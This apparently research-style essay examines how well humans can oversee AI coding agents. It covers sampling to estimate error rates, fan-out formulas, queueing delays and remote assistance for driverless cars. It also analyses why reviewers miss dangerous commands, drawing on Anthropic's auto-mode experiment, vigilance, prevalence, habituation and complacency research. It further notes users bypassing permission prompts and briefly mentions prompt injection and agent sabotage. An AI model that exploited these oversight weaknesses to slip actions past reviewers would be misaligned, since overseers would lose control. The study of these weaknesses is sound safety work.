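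Overseers who use benchmarks to decide how often to check an agent may check far too rarely. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. If the risk of failure is constant over time, an agent that succeeds on 46% of three-hour tasks is 80% reliable over stretches of about 52 minutes. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that estimates of how long agents stay 80% reliable are 33 times as long when extrapolated from benchmark scores as the stretches seen inside OpenAI.

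### Sampling a common error

An overseer who only wants to know how often agents make mistakes can review a random sample. Suppose about 5% of actions contain an error, and a company wants to estimate that figure to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. If the agents take 10,000 actions, the company has to review 1,544 of them. The sample rises to 1,822 for a million actions and 1,825 for 100 million, an 18% increase for 10,000 times as many actions. Reviewing the largest sample takes about 30 hours at one minute per action.

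Liang's model assumes that meaningful verification has to inspect at least some fixed fraction of the output. Estimating a common error rate is an exception, because the number of reviews needed hardly depends on the total amount of output.

The sample has to be random, and it should come from many different runs. If one misunderstanding at the start of a run causes a hundred errors, a hundred actions from that run provide little more information than one. A sample also describes only the agents and the work it came from. A company that wants a separate figure for each of 50 kinds of work needs 50 samples, and has to take new ones when a new model replaces the old one. The human effort required therefore depends more on the variety of agent work than on its volume.

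### Ruling out a rare one

Sampling is much less useful for rare errors. If a share p of all actions is dangerous, the chance that n random reviews include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so after n clean reviews, reviewers can be 95% confident that p is below about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A run of 300 clean reviews rules out a rate of dangerous actions above 1%, and 3,000 rule out a rate above 0.1%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about 3 million clean reviews. At a minute each, that is 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work for one person. If a single dangerous action turns up, the number of reviews needed rises to about 4.7 million.

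All this assumes that reviewers recognise every dangerous action they see. If their hit rate is h, a dangerous action in the sample reveals itself only with probability h, and the requirement becomes

n = 3 ÷ (h × p)

For a rate of one in a million, a hit rate of 90% raises the number of reviews needed to 3.3 million, and a hit rate of 50% raises it to 6 million. It would be 50 million at a hit rate of 6%, the share of developers who noticed the sabotage in the experiment that Long and colleagues cite. Reviewers who overestimate their hit rate will also overestimate how safe the agents are. At a false alarm rate of 5%, 3 million reviews would produce about 150,000 false alarms to investigate.

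Whether human effort must grow with agent output also depends on what the company wants to guarantee. If it only needs to know that fewer than one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 3,000 clean reviews are enough, however many actions the agents take. But that rate allows up to 1,000 dangerous actions in a million and up to 10,000 in ten million. A company that wants to limit the number of dangerous actions has to review a fixed share of the output. To be 95% confident that there are fewer than ten, perfect reviewers would have to check about 26% of all actions and find nothing, whether the agents took a hundred thousand actions or a billion. For this purpose, human effort grows in proportion to agent output, as Liang's model assumes.

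Reviewing a sample of actions after agents have taken them doesn't prevent the harm those actions cause. If people review a random 1%, they miss about 99% of the dangerous ones and find the rest too late to stop them. Reviewing the same 1% beforehand would stop at most 1% of the dangerous actions. If a company finds in its sample that an agent deleted a database, it can remove the agents' access to its other databases, but it needs a backup to restore the deleted one.

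## How many agents one person can supervise

Most developers supervise their own agents, so it matters how many one person can handle. Fan-out is the number of agents or robots one person can keep working at once. Robotics researchers have tried to calculate fan-out since the early 2000s, and their formulas apply to software agents with some changes.

### Neglect time and interaction time

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich describe how a robot that is ignored works well at first, then reaches an obstacle or drifts off course. They define neglect time as how long the robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again, including time spent thinking.

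A robot with neglect time NT and interaction time IT takes up this share of a person's time:

attention demand = IT ÷ (NT + IT)

Fan-out is the number of robots that would fill all of that time:

fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1

An agent that runs for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention takes up a sixth of its overseer's time, so fan-out is 6. That is a ceiling, because the overseer would have to be busy every minute and no two agents could need attention at once. An overseer who spends only 70% of their time attending to agents can supervise 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 agents, or four in practice.

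Fan-out depends only on the ratio of the two times, so an agent that runs for three hours and then needs a 36-minute review also has a fan-out of 6. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that can reason independently for a long time but needs its instructions in formal logic. Writing those instructions could take so long that the person ends up with less free time than before. They also expect interaction to take more effort as the number of robots grows, because the person has to remember what each one is doing.

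When a robot doesn't need attention, its supervisor can manage more robots or do other work. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) assesses both options using neglect tolerance, a robot's capacity to work without attention.

The formula assumes identical machines, but for a mixture the overseer's workload is the sum of the shares of time that each agent takes. An agent on a difficult bug that runs for 20 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention takes a third of the overseer's time. An agent on a routine job that runs for 57 minutes and then needs 3 takes 5%. At 70% utilisation, the overseer can supervise one difficult agent and seven routine ones, or two difficult agents and no routine ones.

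### Why queues lengthen

Agents rarely need attention in a neat rotation. In the simplest queue, requests arrive at random, one person handles them in order, and the time each takes varies randomly around an average, the service time. If utilisation is ρ (the Greek letter rho), an average of ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) requests are waiting or in progress. A new request has to wait for all of them, so its mean wait is

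mean wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) service times

The average wait is 2.3 service times at 70% utilisation, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. If reviews take four minutes on average, these waits are about 9 minutes, 36 minutes and an hour and a quarter. The wait grows so steeply because an overseer can't use quiet periods to review requests that haven't arrived yet. When three requests arrive together, a backlog forms, and an overseer with only 5% of their time free takes a long time to clear it.

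Uneven review times lengthen the queue further. Suppose nine requests in ten take one minute to review and the tenth takes 31. The average is still four minutes, but the mean wait at 70% utilisation rises from 9 minutes to 28 because many short requests wait behind a long one.

This model assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate however long the queue is. If a fixed group of agents each stop while they wait, requests arrive more slowly as the queue grows, because a stopped agent can't make another request. The table shows the averages for one overseer whose agents run for an average of 20 minutes between requests and need an average of 4 minutes of the overseer's time for each one, with both times varying at random.

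| Agents | Overseer's utilisation | Mean wait for attention | Agents running on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 0.7 minutes | 1.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 minutes | 3.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 10.4 minutes | 4.6 |
| 12 | 99.7% | 24 minutes | 5.0 |

With six agents, the mean wait is about a third of the 17 minutes that the simplest queueing model gives at the same utilisation, but agents sit idle while they wait. Going from six agents to twelve adds only one running agent on average and leaves the overseer with almost no breaks. No more than five agents can run on average, however many there are, because each four minutes of the overseer's attention keeps one agent running for 20 minutes.

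### An experiment with four drones

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

WT is the time a drone spends waiting because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. For the agents that run for 20 minutes and need 4 minutes of the operator's time, a four-minute wait lowers fan-out from 6 to 3.5. With 3.5 machines, the operator still has time to spare, because waiting doesn't use it up, but on average one machine is below standard at any moment. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to a machine while it waits.

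Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them serving or trainee officers, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves, but the operators had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. The researchers assigned three people to each of four levels of computer support, which ranged from a table of times to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required new plans and one with 13.

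Unnoticed problems caused an average delay of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues. Delays from unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting in the formula, predicted capacity in the busier session fell by 36% with the most automated system and by up to 67% with less automated ones.

One of the tools seems to have made things worse. It highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended schedule changes to avoid them. Operators became fixated on improving the schedule and lost track of what the drones were doing.

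The comparison between tools is weak because there were only three people at each level. Operators also always had four drones, so the capacities were calculated without observing anyone supervise a fifth. The figure for unnoticed problems may also be too high. The software started timing an interaction when the operator selected a drone, so it could count someone who had seen a problem and was still thinking about it as unaware.

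### Evidence on the 70% limit

Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. That is a reason to leave operators some slack, but Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment shows why limiting how busy they are isn't enough. They counted a problem as unnoticed only while the operator was inactive, so the longest delays came when people had time to act. They add that operators with too little to do can get bored and lose track of a situation.

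Queueing theory doesn't single out 70% either, because the mean wait in the simplest queue rises smoothly, from 1.5 service times at 60% utilisation to 2.3 at 70% and 4 at 80%. The actual delay depends on the length of each task. At 70% utilisation, a decision that takes five seconds waits about 12 seconds on average, while a half-hour review waits 70 minutes. Cummings and Mitchell call utilisation a gross measure because it doesn't distinguish between different kinds of interaction. For software agents, 70% is a reasonable planning figure, but an organisation should check it against the errors and delays it sees.

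### Remote assistance for driverless cars

The ratios are much higher for driverless taxis. As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). Counting only cars on the road gives a lower ratio, because some of the fleet is always parked or charging.

Waymo's other figures give an upper limit on how much help its cars receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week. With more than 400,000 weekly rides, that is less than 1 minute 46 seconds per ride, or about 74 seconds if the staff are busy 70% of the time. The actual average may be far lower, but outsiders can't calculate it. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, the seven driverless-car companies it covers all refused to disclose how often remote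 staff intervene.

Several features of the job make a high ratio of cars to staff possible. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo's staff advise the car instead of driving it, and that the car can reject their suggestions. Cars from several companies also try to reach a safe state, usually by pulling over, if they can't contact a person in time.

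The staff can also share a queue. If 70 people can each take any request and are busy 90% of the time, the mean wait is about 4% of the average time it takes to handle a request, compared with nine times that average for one equally busy person. Developers can't pool their agents' requests as easily, because a colleague would first have to learn what the agent was building and why, while an assistant can often understand a blocked lane from the car's cameras.

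A ratio of agents to supervisors that works for the company may still be too high for safety. The Markey report describes an incident in which a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The report doesn't establish whether the assistant's workload played a part.

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance for self-driving cars. China long required about one remote operator for every three cars but has since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress. At that ratio, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. China adopted the rule partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, so the ratio isn't simply an estimate of how many cars a person can handle.

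### How many agents developers run

Most people who use coding agents run one or two at a time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports on users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in the week before 11 June 2026. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once. Within OpenAI, only 11% of users never ran more than one agent at once, and 29% ran five or more at once at some point. These figures are based on each user's peak, and agents counted as running at once if they overlapped for more than 30 seconds.

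*Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, by jellyfishresearch, reports 30 days of Claude Code data in which 84% of users peaked at one or two agents running at once and fewer than 5% reached four. Even users with higher peaks spent more than 80% of their active time with a single agent running.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff generated in January 2026. Six of them ran an average of between 1.05 and 1.52 agents at a time, not counting subagents, while the seventh averaged at least 2.32. The seventh also had the largest estimated time savings, but METR cautions that running more agents may not have caused the savings and that some of the extra tasks may have been less valuable.

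*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes an enthusiast who runs three to eight agents in a grid of terminal windows. He also starts refactors (reorganisations of existing code) that take one or two hours on four projects at once, so that they run while he is busy with something else. Long tasks like these increase neglect time (how long an agent can work unattended), at least until the results come back.

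These figures don't measure how many agents a person can supervise well. A person may run one agent because they have only one task, or run eight without reading what the agents produce. *The Orchestration Tax is You* (Osmani, 2026) recommends running only as many agents as one can review properly. Osmani puts that number in the low single digits for most people, judging from his own experience rather than from measurements.

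The experiment by Long and colleagues tests fan-out more directly. The 16 developers had 20 minutes to complete six small coding tickets. With the planner and dashboard, they ran an average of 3.25 agents at their peak, and 14 developers finished all six tickets. Without these tools, the average peak was 2.31 agents, and eight developers finished. But the developers didn't have to review code or merge changes, so the experiment shows how many agents they could keep busy. They would probably have managed fewer if they had also had to check the work.

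### What is different about software agents

Agents that interrupt less often don't necessarily have a longer neglect time. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to decide whether to allow an action, so the user no longer has to approve each one. In *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's Claude website, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the previous default. If neglect time also rose ninefold, from 20 minutes to 180, and interaction time stayed at 4 minutes, fan-out would rise from 6 to 46.

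Yet an engineer interviewed by Vorwerck usually runs three or four sessions in auto mode, and there are good reasons not to run 46. Auto mode removes approval prompts, but these are brief, and most of the work of reviewing results remains. Neglect time (how long an agent can be left alone) also depends on how long the agent's work stays acceptable, and an agent can go wrong without asking the supervisor anything.

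An overseer also needs time to get reoriented when returning to an agent. Cummings and Mitchell include this time in interaction time, but they couldn't measure it separately. In *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, Scholtz considered both reorientation and intervention time when studying whether one person could control several semi-autonomous vehicles. A map shows a drone operator much of what they need to know, but an overseer of a coding agent may have to reread the instructions, the plan and the changed files. If that adds two minutes to each four-minute review, fan-out falls from 6 to 4.3, and at 70% utilisation the overseer can supervise three agents.

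More capable agents could make supervision harder. METR (2026) ran a two-day exercise in which staff simulated working with agents that could handle tasks 17 times as long as February 2026 agents could. Most participants estimated they would get only three to five times as much done. On the second day, one participant was fully occupied with understanding what two colleagues' agents had built.

Osmani suggests letting results accumulate and reviewing several in one sitting, so that an overseer switches less often between reviews and other work. Agents then wait longer for a response, which is fine if they have finished their tasks but delays any that need an answer to continue.

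Overseers can't always tell which agents need attention. Some of the developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed watched for a spinner to stop, which doesn't show whether an agent has finished or is stuck. In the experiment, developers rated how well they noticed that an agent had finished or needed them, and the dashboard raised the average rating from 3.6 to 6.2 on a seven-point scale.

A dashboard is less useful when an agent goes wrong but keeps running. Long and colleagues note that recognising the problem may require looking at the code. One participant reported being less likely to inspect the work deeply when the tool presented a plan to follow.

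Such failures can make fan-out look far higher than it is. If an agent works for an hour, reports back and needs four minutes of attention, the simple formula gives 60 ÷ 4 + 1 = 16 agents. But if the agent always goes wrong after 20 minutes, its neglect time is only 20 minutes, and it then spends 40 minutes waiting for someone to notice. Cummings and Mitchell's formula gives 20 ÷ (4 + 40) + 1, or about 1.5. The overseer could avoid the 40-minute wait by checking every 20 minutes, but at four minutes a check, they could supervise at most six agents instead of 16.

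## How reliability changes as reviews pile up

The fan-out formulas account for the time each check takes, but not for differences in quality between checks. An overseer who has approved fifty prompts may read the next one less carefully than the first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how often people catch a dangerous request and how that rate changes over a session.

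### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester allowed it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

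The human reviewers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Claude Code's AI reviewer, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also counted how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out how many commands both stopped, only one stopped, and neither stopped.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
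| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Early in a session, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they caught about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline accounts for few of the misses. If they had kept their early rate throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed 874.

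Even the fall from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to load. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people rather than the same person fresh and tired. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the command's position at random, or how many testers saw it late. People who get through fifty prompts may be the ones who click fastest, and they might have missed the command at the fifth prompt too. Assigning session lengths at random would have helped rule this out.

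The test environment could have biased the result in either direction. Testers had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people in laboratory searches miss fewer rare targets when finding them earns a reward. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual.

Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, though the size of the gap depends on them. It also doesn't give false alarm rates for the experiment, although a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour, but wanted more independent confirmation of the announcement's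 claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

The testers' hit rate is also weak evidence of what a careful person could do. Anthropic conceded in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

People do much better when they expect danger. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses more than 40,000 runs of a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands under time pressure. The game warned players about threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats. Players missed a third of the threats overall, but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones. They may know more about commands than the average tester, but the result makes it unlikely that ignorance of commands explains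 most of Anthropic's 86% miss rate.

The players' caution led to many false alarms. They refused a harmless command to clear old build files 45% of the time. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players also missed threats that looked routine. The threat they missed most often, 64.7% of the time, was a request to run a project's "analyze" script, even though the log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside server.

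### Approval rates in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through without reading. The approval rate alone can't establish this, because if one request in 1,000 deserved refusal, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

Anthropic compares this with the plans Claude presents before it starts work, 39% of which users reject. The contrast shows that users are willing to say no. But people may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, and they rarely have a preference about a command that lists files. Some of the gap therefore exists because plans give users more to object to, not because users review them more closely.

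Standing permissions are stronger evidence that people want to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover any Python or Node program, so in practice they allow almost anything. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed the permission system or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed.

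*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same behaviour among users of OpenAI's Codex. A sizable minority of users inside the company set a rule allowing every command beginning with "python". Such a rule stops prompts from appearing for the actions it covers, so the person's hit rate for those actions is zero.

Even developers who review code carefully often approve some of their agents' actions without looking closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

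Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to say they often approved some type of action without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the rest). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they heard of and how carefully they reviewed actions. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of what changed, also reported reviewing several types of action more closely, including destructive commands.

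### Fading attention over a long watch

Psychologists have studied long periods of monitoring since the Second World War, when radar operators were missing submarines. In 1948 Norman Mackworth reported an experiment in which people watched a clock hand for two hours. The hand moved in equal steps, but about 12 times every half hour it jumped twice as far, and the watchers had to report each double jump. They missed about 16% in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and the rate changed little after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

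Approval prompts give a distracted person more time than Mackworth's clock did. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in the classic experiments were brief, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. An approval prompt also stays up until the person answers it, so a few seconds of inattention needn't cause a miss.

The best field evidence comes from medical images, and it casts doubt on a large effect there. In a trial published in 2016, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied pairs of readers who each examined the same batches of mammograms, taken from about 1.2 million women in England's breast screening programme. In one group, the second reader went through each batch in reverse order, so that the two readers wouldn't both be most tired on the same cases. If attention faded badly during a batch, the pairs reading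 in opposite orders should have found more cancers. The detection rate was 0.88% for those pairs and 0.87% for the others.

The hit rate of Mackworth's watchers dropped by about an eighth between the first half hour and the second, while that of the testers in Anthropic's experiment dropped by about 70%. Fading attention may explain part of the testers' drop, but probably not all of it.

### Missing what rarely appears

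People also miss things more often when those things are rare, even early in a session, which is called the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for targets. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, separates two possible causes. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The criterion is how much evidence they want before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) says that earlier research has consistently attributed the effect mainly to the criterion. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more targets.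 They may also stop searching sooner.

A shift in the criterion can make a reviewer miss many more dangerous cases, even when the reviewer's ability to tell safe from dangerous stays the same. For example, a reviewer might start with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. In the simplest version of the theory, where the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, if the reviewer becomes so reluctant to flag cases that the false alarm rate falls to 0.5%, the hit rate falls to 64%. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the hit rate is 43%.

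Researchers disagree about what causes the prevalence effect. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in 2007 that people get used to pressing the "no target" key and press it before they can stop themselves. In their experiment, the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group then found that in a harder search, a simulated baggage check, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. The key-pressing explanation still seems relevant to approval prompts, which people answer with the same keystroke nearly every time. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), based on a study of 60 people, offers another explanation, which would make the effect partly a failure of sustained attention.

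The effect of rarity can also depend on feedback. When people sort items into categories without learning whether they were right, they can start to see a rare category where it isn't, instead of missing it as they usually would. Caruso and colleagues cite a road-hazard experiment in which rarity made people miss more hazards only if they received feedback. Studies with radiologists have given mixed results. Approval prompts give users partial feedback. Users aren't told whether their decisions were right, but each approval that causes no visible trouble suggests that danger is rare.

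This could explain why even fresh testers did badly. Someone who has approved thousands of harmless commands at work may expect the first prompt of a study to be harmless too. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare experienced users with newcomers.

If the rarity of errors does make reviewers more likely to miss them, that is another reason more reliable agents can be harder to oversee. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

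### Getting used to the request

Habituation means that people respond less to something as it keeps recurring. With approval prompts, it leads to approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that the more approvals users see, the less attention they pay to each. Unlike the prevalence effect, habituation depends on how often a person has seen the request itself, so it should get worse with every prompt.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people whose real work on GitHub, a site for sharing code, included repeatedly reviewing agents' pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting approval. The reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their inline comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the earlier and later halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving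 and 28% became less so.

Yu and colleagues tested several other explanations. The pull requests didn't get smaller, and the increase was more closely related to each reviewer's experience than to the date. In the same projects, approvals of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

The remaining explanation is that the agents got better. Yu and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality. They regard the drop in comments as a sign of habituation, because reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would still inspect the code just as thoroughly. But better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. Counting the defects later found in approved changes would help settle the question.

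The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Pull requests may spend most of that time waiting in a queue, so the delay doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading them.

### Complacency when other work competes

A person can also miss a failure because they are busy with something else. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched the engines. They were also supposed to notice when that system failed to correct a fault. They caught 82% of these failures when the system's reliability kept changing, but only 33% when its reliability was constant. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures.

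Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises their conclusion that complacency is a matter of attention, because people look less at whatever a machine is handling. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't remove it. Neville Moray had objected that a miss doesn't prove complacency, because someone who checks a reliable machine only occasionally may be dividing their time sensibly and will still miss some failures. That is a reasonable point for an overseer with limited attention, although the missed failures cause the same harm.

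Coding with an agent creates this kind of competition from the start, because the person approving commands is also trying to finish a task. This may also help explain the fresh testers' failures.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how long people stay alert after seeing an agent fail. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and an agent to write the code. Two of the six solutions had a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the automatic checks. Two more visibly failed the checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the tasks where they left the defect in, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

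Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Over all the tasks, people did no better after a visible failure than before one (40% against 39%). If the finding holds up in a larger study, a single correct result is enough to undo most of the extra care people take after a visible failure.

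Anthropic's experiment can't show how much each of these mechanisms contributed, because it combined a rare dangerous command, repetitive prompts and testers who had coding to do. Another experiment could separate the mechanisms by varying the share of dangerous prompts independently of the total number of prompts, and by giving some people no other task.

### What a second reviewer adds

An organisation could ask two people to approve each action and stop it if either refuses. If each misses 86.4% of dangerous commands and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 74.6% (0.864 × 0.864), so the pair will catch about 25%. Reviewers who have seen more than 50 prompts catch only 5% each, so two of them would catch just under 10%. Beating auto mode's 89% would take 16 independent reviewers, even at the lower miss rate of 86.4%.

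The gain shrinks if the reviewers tend to miss the same commands. With a miss rate m and a correlation r between their misses,

hit rate of the pair = 1 − m² − r × m × (1 − m)

Two testers catch 19.5% at a correlation of 0.5 and 13.6% at a correlation of 1, the same as one tester alone. Some correlation is likely, because some dangerous commands look harmless to everybody and two colleagues may be tired at the same hour. A second reviewer also doubles the working time and adds false alarms. If each reviewer refuses 3% of safe requests, the pair refuses nearly 6%.

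A person and an AI reviewer might have less similar blind spots. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives an example in which a person catches 80% of hazards and an AI catches 60%. If their errors are unrelated, only 8% of hazards get past both.

Anthropic's counts can be used to check that assumption. Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it wrongly allowed, about 5%. If their errors were unrelated to auto mode's, they should have caught about 16 of those 116. Together, the testers and auto mode stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. People this inattentive add almost nothing as a second check, especially on the commands that auto mode gets wrong.

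Experiments on pairs of human searchers have had conflicting results. In Wolfe's experiments, two people searching together didn't find more rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study in which double reading did reduce the prevalence effect.

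### Planted cases, breaks and required reasons

Becker and colleagues list several obvious remedies for missing rare targets, many of which have failed in the laboratory. Showing searchers which parts of an image they hadn't looked at didn't help. Making them wait before answering didn't remove the effect of rarity, nor did splitting the image in half. Video recording improved detection overall but left rare targets at the same disadvantage. These results give little reason to expect that a short delay on the "approve" button will make people read what they're approving.

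Planting known targets has worked better. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one version, they mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a T, and the screen pointed it out after the student answered. With these added, students found more of the Ts in the original displays, without a significant rise in false alarms. Wolfe's original version, which used a burst of frequent targets, did increase false alarms.

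The extra displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, and Becker and colleagues conclude that the resulting change in people's expectations matters more than the feedback. Doing the same for approval prompts could take many planted cases. If one real prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a company would have to add about 110 dangerous-looking prompts for every 1,000 real ones to bring the combined share to 10%.

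The planted cases also have to resemble the real danger. When students searched for both Ts and Os, the planted displays mostly improved detection of the letter they contained more often. An overseer who practises on commands that wipe a disk may get no better at spotting a script that leaks a password.

Airport screening systems in many countries already plant fictitious weapons in X-ray images of bags and tell screeners when they have found one, mainly to train them and monitor their performance. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

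Planted cases can at least reveal a poor hit rate, which ordinary approval records can't. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an overseer who misses one should take a break, switch tasks or retrain. But one miss is weak evidence. Even after 20 planted cases, a person who caught 10 could plausibly have a true hit rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so it makes more sense to pool results across a team.

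Telling people what they missed may also help. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, since every group received the feedback. But the result shows that reviewers can improve during a session, at least over six varied tasks.

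There is some experimental evidence that breaks help with simple monitoring. Mackworth's watchers avoided the decline when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks and rotation for people who oversee agents, but they don't test either. In Anthropic's experiment, a break that fully restored a tired tester would have brought the hit rate back to only about 17%.

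Mitchell and colleagues also propose asking overseers to give reasons at high-stakes moments, for instance by naming the assumption behind an approval. Answering takes more thought than clicking, but people may dislike it, and an overseer who answers hundreds of times a day could get used to the question too. Such questions are practical only if few prompts reach a person. Fewer prompts may help in any case, since *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make an agent less safe.

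## Measuring workload by questionnaire and performance

If an organisation could tell that a reviewer was becoming overloaded, it could send them fewer actions before they began to miss problems. Measuring mental workload, the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up, might give that warning. Utilisation doesn't measure workload, because two reviewers can be equally busy with decisions that need very different amounts of concentration.

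Researchers cannot observe mental workload directly, so they ask people about it, test how much capacity those people have left for another task, or look for physical signs of it, such as changes in heart rate.

### The six scales of NASA-TLX

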